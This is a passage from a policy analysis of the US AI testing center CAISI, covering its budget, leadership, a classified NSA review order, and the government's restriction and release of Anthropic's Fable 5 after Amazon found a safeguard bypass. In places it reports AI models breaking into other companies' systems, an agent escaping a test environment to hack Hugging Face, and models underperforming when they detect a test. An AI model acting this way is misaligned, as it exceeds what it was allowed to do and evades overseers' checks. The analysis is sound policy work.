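NIST as a whole has been shrinking. Positions in its research account fell 8%, from 2,675 in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 in fiscal 2026. Many of the 2025 positions were already empty for at least part of the year, since the staff did the equivalent of only 2,218 full-time jobs. Despite the cuts, AI positions rose from 81 to 93. The administration therefore seems to have protected AI, but CAISI still relies on NIST's offices for hiring, contracts and computers.

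Appropriations also don't seem to be the only constraint. In fiscal 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only $38 million of it. Most of the rest appears to have carried over into 2026, when the agency planned to commit $70 million. It is unclear how much of the uncommitted money belonged to CAISI, and some delay is normal with research contracts. But NIST was also slow to fill its AI positions, with the equivalent of 67 full-time staff for 81 posts. If hiring remains slow, a larger budget won't lead to more testing straight away.

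Pay is one reason hiring is hard. In the 2027 request, NIST budgeted $143,913 for most technical posts and $169,279 for senior ones. Individual salaries may be higher, but even the senior figure is well below $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, which IFP took as the midpoint for technical staff. IFP thinks team leaders and senior researchers would have to earn more than that, which is possible under special rules for senior scientists and for posts outside the normal civil service.

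Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged at a House hearing in July that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He said it should therefore attract talented people for "tours of duty". That is a sensible way to recruit people who would never accept a government salary for a whole career. But when someone leaves after two years, the center loses much of what they learned about eliciting a model's best performance. Some would also return to companies whose models they had tested. Conflict-of-interest rules can reduce that problem, but the strictest ones would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

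### Three leaders in four months

The center's leadership was less stable than its budget in 2026. In April the government hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days later, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would become acting head. In November the center still had no permanent leader.

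Raman may be a capable acting head, but he also runs an agency with about 2,700 positions during a fight over its budget, so he can't give CAISI the attention a full-time director could. The head of CAISI has to persuade companies to share more than they must, argue for funding and decide which tests to drop when two important models come out in the same week. An acting head can do all of this, but companies and other agencies know that the next director may want something different.

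Burns's removal may do more lasting harm than the vacancy. Few people outside the AI companies have worked on the most capable models, so the center needs to recruit from those companies. After April, an Anthropic researcher considering a government job had reason to wonder whether having worked there would count against them. The effect on other companies' staff is harder to guess. Some may have seen the removal as a quarrel with one company, and others as a sign that a job at the center can disappear for political reasons.

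### Six times or eight times

Transformer wrote in July that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, and ABC News wrote in November that CAISI's $10 million was about one-eighth of the British budget. The ratios differ because Transformer included the loan, for a total of about $15 million, while ABC News counted only the $10 million from Congress. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The sixfold figure better describes the center's resources in fiscal 2026, but if the loan has run out, the eightfold figure is now the better one.

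The memo published by the Federation of American Scientists made an older comparison, which put the American budget at roughly one-tenth of the British one. It also says Britain's initial funding for the institute was £100 million (about $125 million), which may not be an annual budget.

Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. Its budget is almost six times as large, so it would have up to about twice as much money per employee. It presumably spends part of the difference on computing and outside research, both of which CAISI's small budget limits. The British government also has to compete with AI companies for staff, so UK AISI's size suggests that a public body can recruit in this field if it has enough money and some stability.

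The institute's leadership hasn't been entirely settled either. In September 2025 it got an interim director, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. But people like him bring useful connections, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI has some flexible hiring rules of its own. For example, it can borrow employees from universities and other agencies, although IFP regards such loans as a stopgap.

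IFP makes the gap look much larger by comparing each budget with total government spending. By that measure, the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain. The measure reflects priorities, but it is a poor measure of need, because testing a model costs about the same in Washington as in London, and a country five times as large doesn't need five times as many tests. The absolute gap of about $70 million is more useful. Other US bodies with relevant experts, such as the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, also spend money on AI tests that doesn't appear in CAISI's budget. Comparing the two centers' budgets therefore exaggerates the difference between the governments, though probably not between the centers themselves.

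### Would more money bring influence?

According to Transformer, many people think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led OpenAI's work on model alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. The center's published work supports its reputation, because a mediocre team would be unlikely to produce it on this budget. The center estimated how often cheating caused errors in its own benchmarks, and its staff gave statistical advice that was more careful than common practice.

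Talent can make up for a small staff in designing a test, since one good researcher may see a flaw that ten others miss. It helps less with running the test many times, reading thousands of transcripts or covering several new models in a month. NIST's targets reflect this, as it expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 with the increase and four without it. The center had already published five in fiscal 2026, so the lower target looks cautious. The number of reports is also a poor measure of the work done, because a quick check of one model's hacking ability counts as much as a year-long uplift trial.

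Transformer argues that more money alone wouldn't give the center authority, because neither federal officials nor companies have to listen to it. The events of June 2026 support this. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the government's order took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, yet the center's findings apparently had little effect on the decision. A larger staff might have produced a better briefing, but it probably wouldn't have changed who made the decision.

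UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, yet Transformer finds it more influential within its government than CAISI is within the US government. In documents on their mid-2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic also credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though developers choose what to publish. Legal authority can't explain the difference, because neither institute has it. Money may explain part of it, since a well-funded institute finds more and can spare staff to advise other departments. Leung's closeness to the prime minister may explain as much, and two institutes are too few to separate these causes.

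Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that a modest increase, to the $20 million a year proposed in one House bill, would let the center do much the same work "a little bit better". That seems right for the first few million dollars. The $100 million that the bill's sponsor thinks the center will eventually need could pay for things it can't do now, such as regular uplift trials. Any new staff would still need a director who stays long enough to organise their work.

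## What changed when testing became classified?

Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, the NSA now decides in secret whether an American model is dangerously good at hacking. A week after the order, news outlets reported that officials had told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments. The center has published three since then, all on Chinese models, so the public has lost less than the reports suggested, and it was already learning little about American models. The bigger change is that outsiders can't check the test that determines which models the government reviews, or even read the rules of the review.

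### The order step by step

Section 3 of the order, as the White House published it, sets out the following sequence:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that description.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department.
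4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public release. The limit also applies only to models that the NSA has already found to be covered, and the order sets no deadline for that decision. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. CAISI and UK AISI produced their limited assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability within a week of its release, so a month is probably enough for a set of hacking tests, but it is far too short for an uplift trial.

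The threshold concerns hacking alone. A model could be excellent at designing pathogens and never become a covered frontier model.

NIST has only a consulting role. When the three lead agencies design the benchmark and the framework, they must consult officials including the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director. But NIST isn't on the list of those the NSA director consults about a particular model, and the order doesn't mention CAISSI. The NSA may ask CAISSI for help but doesn't have to. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

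The last clause of the section rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a system without a statute, and the order invokes none. The order therefore probably couldn't have created one even without this clause. The clause also applies only to this section, so the government can still restrict a model under other laws. It did so ten days later, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

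The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the benchmark needs and who should do the technical work. It also points out that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if the criteria for covered models are too narrow. It adds that holding sensitive details about many companies' models in one place would make federal systems an attractive target.

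### A finished framework that nobody has published

The order's deadline for the benchmark and the framework was 1 August, and two days later a White House official said the work was done. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official gave no details about what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents made testing more urgent, but a benchmark of hacking ability reveals little about whether a model would break into a company's systems without being asked.

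Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, distinguishes two layers of secrecy. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework, which sets the terms of the review, is unclassified but the White House has chosen not to release it. It is hard to argue that publishing the framework would damage national security, since it isn't classified and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have already reviewed a draft.

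Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), three people familiar with the policy said that it exempts open-weight models. The exemption looks odd on security grounds alone. A developer can't take back weights once people have downloaded them, so a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The likely reasons for the exemption are that open models have been less capable than the best closed ones and that Chinese developers would be very unlikely to submit theirs to the NSA. But an American company could in principle release an open-weight model that exceeded the threshold, and the framework would not apply.

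By early September the secrecy was itself in dispute. Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish it, and that open-source developers had largely missed out on the preview. The complaint that the secrecy is unfair is reasonable, because a company that has read the rules can plan a release date around them, while a smaller rival that hasn't seen them has to guess.

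CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on 13 October. Conner lists several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing could greatly reduce the quality of testing, because it would end UK AISI's tests of unreleased American models, which are the best second opinion available.

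The text doesn't appear to have been published since then, and no one appears to have publicly named a model that went through the framework or that the NSA has declared covered. This is only weak evidence that the framework is not being used, because the companies at the August meeting accepted it and any reviews would be confidential.

The nearest public example predates the framework. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as evidence of a licensing regime that is voluntary in name only. The left-leaning think tank has a point about the pressure on OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The episode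 also followed the order's sequence fairly closely, with a preview for the government, then trusted partners, then everybody. Outsiders can't tell whether a test result had anything to do with the twelve-day wait. Before the benchmark was finished, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government had hired none of the experts it needed and described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. The government may have a much better basis for its decisions now, but it has given the public no way to know.

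### The instruction to stop publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's summary identifies one of those officials as Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. The previous week, OpenAI had urged the government to strengthen the center.

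Budd (2026), a Republican senator, objected in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the center's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise", wanted it to work with the center, and asked the White House only to let the center publish "to the extent possible". In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. An Associated Press story it carried in November still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

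That description is not literally true. CAISI published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and of GLM-5.3 in September, and NIST has kept issuing guidance, including a draft on uplift studies in November. The center published three reports on Chinese models in the nine months before the instruction and three more in the six months after it.

Three explanations could reconcile the two accounts. The pause may have been short, since the Journal described it as lasting only while officials implemented the order. It may have covered only some models. Or the White House may now approve reports one by one. A pause on only some models fits best, because all three later reports concern open-weight Chinese models, which the framework reportedly leaves out. The questions from Congress also make more sense if members had American models in mind, since by August they could read two new reports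 on Chinese ones. The instruction isn't public, so this explanation remains a guess.

If the pause applied to American models, it had little visible effect. The center had long since stopped devoting reports to them, and it still published some of their hacking scores in July. The pause may have kept CAISI from resuming those reports, since the center had signed agreements with three more American developers just a month before the pause.

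The center has published no model assessment since 17 September, a gap of eleven weeks by early December. There was a longer gap between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. The latest gap could just as easily come from staff departures as from a new order not to publish.

### An informal line to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Their account doesn't name the office, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. Critics worry that officials could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

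Both could happen. The president could always influence CAISSI, because the commerce secretary, who oversees NIST, is a political appointee. But a report that goes up through NIST passes through scientists and managers whose reputation depends on sound measurement, and it leaves a record of drafts and approvals. An informal line may leave no record, so if a finding disappeared, Congress would have trouble working out who had stopped it. But CAISSI's main weakness in June seems to have been that decision-makers didn't listen to it, and a direct line could help with that. The arrangement would be easier to defend if it were formal and the center kept the right to publish.

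The White House has also set up a new body above the agencies. President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By November the White House said that Trump had formally established the force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. The force's powers and staff are unclear from these announcements, and it isn't known whether it is the office that CAISSI's staff report to.

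The choice of chair suggests where the administration thinks the expertise lies. Together with the NSA's role under the order, it puts intelligence officials in charge of both the test and policy coordination. They may do the work well, but their agencies usually publish much less than NIST, and neither body has explained how it would check the promises AI companies made in September's White House accord.

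### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The NSA is well suited to the job because its staff know foreign hackers' methods and have the security clearances and secure computers needed for classified work.

Some secrecy is also necessary for the test to work. If the tasks became public, later models would learn the answers in training, and a developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it to avoid a review. A detailed account of the attacks a model had carried out would help criminals, and foreign spies would learn from it which model was most worth stealing.

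These arguments are much weaker for summary results. Nobody could build an attack from the percentages in CAISI's July reports, for example. The government could publish summaries like these and still withhold the details.

The main drawback of secrecy is that mistakes are harder to find. Suppose the benchmark had 40 tasks, chosen at random from a larger class, and a model became covered if it solved at least half of them in one attempt each. A model that could solve 45% of tasks in the larger class would still reach the threshold by luck about three times in ten, and one that could solve 55% would miss it about once in five. More tasks would reduce these errors, and the NSA may well use hundreds. Outsiders can't check whether it does, or whether it accounts for cheating or for a model that performs below its ability when it detects a test.

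A mistake either delays a harmless product or deprives hospitals and power companies of the head start that the order was meant to give them. The Federation of American Scientists objects to the NSA both setting and applying the standard, and adds that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to the best model is valuable, so a company that doesn't get it will want to know why, but the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

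The NSA also has its own uses for a model that is unusually good at finding flaws, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. The order subjects the government's access to "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure, but those limits are presumably in the framework, which the public can't read.

Some checks remain, because the order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. The most useful check in practice is probably that a developer that has run its own hacking tests would notice a result that made no sense. This works better against a score that is too high than one that is too low, because a developer has little reason to complain when the NSA decides that its model needs no review.

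### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

The clearest public evidence of what the security agencies can do with a frontier AI finding comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Much of cryptography relies on problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, so NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards based on different problems, and organisations are gradually adopting the new standards.

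On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" that move. The same day, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* (ONCD is Cairncross's office) explained that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

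On the public record, the two developers found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models themselves, and they told the government although nothing in the order required them to. Their statement doesn't mention the classified benchmark or a government review. A 30-day review might have missed the weaknesses altogether, since finding such weaknesses can take a lot of computing power and someone has to think of looking for them.

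The NSA may already have known about the weaknesses. The agency says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, and it guards its codebreaking successes closely. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether it knew. He argues that if the NSA did find the weaknesses earlier and kept them for its own use, the country could have avoided a rushed and expensive migration. There is no public evidence that this happened, and the question arises largely because the NSA breaks codes as well as doing testing and defense.

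Once the companies had reported the weaknesses, the agencies did work that an AI company couldn't easily do. The NSA told operators which encryption methods to find and remove, including some that are common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it also suggested stopgaps for systems that can't change yet, such as longer keys for RSA, an older method. The agencies said they had concluded "in consultation with" the companies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Consulting whoever found a flaw is normal, but it leaves open how far the government could have assessed the findings alone. Because the companies are keeping the exact dates of discovery secret, outsiders also can't tell how quickly the government responded.

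Secrecy about the method was sensible, because a published attack could have put banks and hospitals at risk before they had time to change their systems. The way the news came out was less sensible. On 30 November, two days before the government's warning, Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on the kind of mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, and many people confused the two results. On 3 December, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*. Others tried to work out from the NSA's list which algorithms were vulnerable. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and by the end of the week a US official was assuring reporters that "the world is not ending", according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The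 world is not ending*.

Outside cryptographers examined the published result and within days judged it interesting but no threat to cryptography in use. They could not assess the withheld one. The comparison is a little unfair, since the first result was harmless, which is why Anthropic could publish it. But it shows how much quicker the public gets a reliable answer when experts without clearances can see the evidence.

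The civilian response also fell short. NIST owns the civilian encryption standards, but its only statement that week was brief, named no algorithms and, as Soghoian reads it, expressed confidence only in relation to Anthropic's published work. He found the NSA the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust the agency. NIST did promise a faster timetable for retiring the older standards, but companies that follow it will be replacing their encryption because of a finding they can't examine.

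## Do the government's tests guide its decisions about models?

In the best-documented case so far, the government's tests seem to have had little effect on its decision. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, after researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of one of them. Federal testers had already worked on those safeguards, but nothing required the officials who made the decision to consult the testers. A law that tied a model's release to its measured risk would need a much closer connection between tests and decisions. The state laws and voluntary promises the country now relies on don't require one.

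### Before the release

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It offered Fable 5 to the general public with automatic filters that pass requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. It removed the cyber filters from Mythos 5 and offered it only to a small group of companies that defend networks or run infrastructure. The government therefore had to find out how good the underlying model was at hacking and how well Fable 5's filters would keep that ability from the public.

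The government had its own evidence on the first. TechSpot, drawing on The Economist, reports that Senator Mark Warner quoted the NSA's director as saying that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, during an authorised exercise. This account is several steps removed from the director and omits how much access the model had at the start. Even so, it suggests that the NSA had tested the model directly and was alarmed by the result.

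The evidence on the filters was more reassuring. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking them. No one had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, although UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic didn't say how many of the hours were the US government's. At the launch, it warned that no filter was likely to be perfect, so people could expect someone to find a narrower bypass. Nobody had agreed in advance how serious a bypass had to be to justify withdrawing the model.

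Anthropic decided to release the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's stronger claim that the government had explicitly approved the release. Officials see it differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites sources who said the government had made clear that this would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409. But the order was a week old and its review process didn't exist yet, so there was no official form of approval.

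Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic for reasons unrelated to the filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to the 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. The additions included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

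### From Amazon's report to the directive

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy had mentioned the problem during a White House call about something else, and officials sent him to Bessent. A source for Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, said instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. In both versions, the finding came from a private company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

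The next morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to decide what to do. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". This is the government's only known technical check between Jassy's call and the directive. The NSA had less than a day, and it isn't public whether its staff reproduced the bypass, compared Fable 5 with other models or only read the report. None of the officials Cai and Haslett name as taking part in the meeting or the calls that followed worked for CAISI.

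At about 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow and gave access to only a little of what the filters blocked. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. It said the letter contained no details of the security concern and the government had given it only verbal evidence.

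The two sides described the finding very differently. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and Fox Business reported that it opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7.

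Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts mostly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she may not be representative of outside experts. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). An evaluator can easily test this claim by giving the same software to other public models and checking whether they find the same flaws. CAISI published harder comparisons a month later, but nothing public shows that anyone in the government made this one before the directive.

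The directive also didn't fit the evidence very well. A weakness in Fable 5's filters was no reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had no cyber filters to bypass. A ban on foreign nationals would have left American criminals free to use the bypass. The directive's scope makes more sense as a response to the earlier worry about who was using Mythos, or as the result of the government choosing the quickest legal tool. Amazon's report was probably the trigger for the directive but only part of the reason for it.

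The tool was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose an export licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He considers the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that one provision Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by parties from particular countries, such as Russia and China. But the letter covered every foreign national, and Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

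Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He confirmed that the directive hadn't gone through an interagency review and said the law didn't require one. His testimony is the only known on-the-record statement linking the directive to CAISI. It doesn't establish whether CAISI had warned of a serious risk or been asked about one.

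### How the models came back

CAISI's role is clearer after the directive. Senior technical staff from Anthropic arrived in Washington on 14 June, and the next day Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with them and administration officials, Transformer reports. By 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. Over the following days Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

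On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press. Mythos 5, which has no cyber filters, therefore returned before Fable 5, which has them. That order is reasonable if the government trusted the organisations on the list. The next day, Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5, while other agencies had concluded that it was safe. It isn't public which tests each agency relied on, or whether the Pentagon and the NSA changed their minds.

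Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. DW, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. The best evidence that a government test mattered is Anthropic's account of this stage. The company says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI doesn't appear to have published that finding. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the finding is awkward for the administration, because officials had found the old safeguards inadequate 18 days earlier.

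Political pressure may have mattered just as much. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles, who both attended the first meeting, pushed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. That seems fair, although the government would have been right to reverse itself if it had received a real fix.

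### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a milder version of the same process in the same weeks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later the company released the model to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. Axios reported on 8 July that officials had agreed to a broad launch.

The public technical evidence came from OpenAI, which said that the model was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI added that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined the model with other tools. The government published no finding of its own when it asked for the delay or when it ended the delay. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to both decisions.

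This delay was much less disruptive than the directive, because nobody lost a product they were already using. But outsiders know even less about the reasons for it, since there was no letter that lawyers could examine and no disputed report that security experts could read. OpenAI agreed to the request but said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written an AI bill, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model.

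### Missing evidence or missing procedure?

The government acted about a day after hearing from a private company, gave Anthropic no written findings and has published none since. As far as is known, the government's own testers hadn't found the bypass before Amazon did. These facts could suggest that the government didn't have the evidence, but they don't prove it.

But the government knew a good deal about the underlying model and had helped to test the filters. It apparently lacked only a comparison between what the bypass gave an attacker and what other public models already offered. CAISI could probably have made this comparison in a day or two. No one was required to ask for it, because an is-informed letter doesn't depend on a finding by technical experts and the executive order doesn't mention CAISI. The second explanation therefore seems closer to the truth: the government had evidence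 but no procedure obliging anyone to use it. This also accounts for much of the first explanation, since a proper procedure would have made someone get the missing evidence.

This judgement could be wrong. The NSA or CAISI may have made the comparison in secret and found that Fable 5 offered attackers much more than other models did. In that case the directive was better founded than it looks, and the government's failure was in not explaining it. Officials may also have felt that it was too risky to leave the model available for even one more day, since Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That could justify acting before testing, but a procedure can allow for emergencies by requiring the test within, say, a week of the action.

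The executive order's review process may have supplied some of what was missing, but it was finished only in August and its text is still secret. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raised two questions in June that the public still can't answer: who has the final say if government testers and a developer disagree about how serious a flaw is, and what happens if the 30 days run out before they settle it.

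### What a risk threshold demands of a regulator

A law could replace this kind of improvisation with a threshold. For example, it might forbid the release of any model whose safeguards fail in more than 1% of standard attacks. The regulator would first need definitions of a standard attack and a failure that are precise enough for two testers to get similar results. It would also need access to the version the public will use, including its filters, and would have to test again when the developer changed the filters.

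A regulator would also have to be able to repeat the developer's measurements. Suppose the developer must run 100 attacks and passes if no more than one succeeds. Safeguards that really fail 2% of the time, twice the legal limit, would pass about 40% of the time by luck. If the developer ran the test three times and reported only the best result, they would pass about 79% of the time. A regulator can catch this if it runs its own test, or at least sees the record of every run, but not if it receives only the final figure.

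The severity of a failure is harder to define than its frequency. Anthropic has begun to draft a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, because neither developers nor governments have an agreed standard for when to act. It would score each jailbreak on four points:

1. How far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do.
2. How many different kinds of attack it works for.
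3. How little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack.
4. How easily other people could find it.

Amazon's finding would score very low on the first point by Anthropic's measurements, but high by the administration's description. An agreed scale wouldn't have ended the argument in June, but it would have narrowed it to something a laboratory could measure. The scale would apply to the companies drafting it, so a government that wanted to use it would need people who could tell whether the scoring was too lenient.

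Finally, the law would have to specify who decides, by when, and what happens if the test result is too uncertain to decide the case. If tests show only that a model's failure rate is between 0.5% and 2%, a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer blocks the release, while a rule that puts it on the regulator allows it. More testing would narrow the range, but it would also cost money and delay the release.

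### What the country relies on instead

No federal law sets such a threshold, so the main source of information about American models is still what developers publish about them. CAISI could check a developer's report by repeating a random sample of the tests with the same settings and publishing how often its results matched the developer's. It would need the developer's cooperation to do this. Anthropic promised extensive cooperation when the controls ended, including earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government tests. But this help makes CAISI more dependent on the company it is checking, and a developer that had fallen out with the government could withdraw it.

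Two states have turned some of this reporting into a legal duty. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Their main terms differ as follows:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
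| Main recipient of reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

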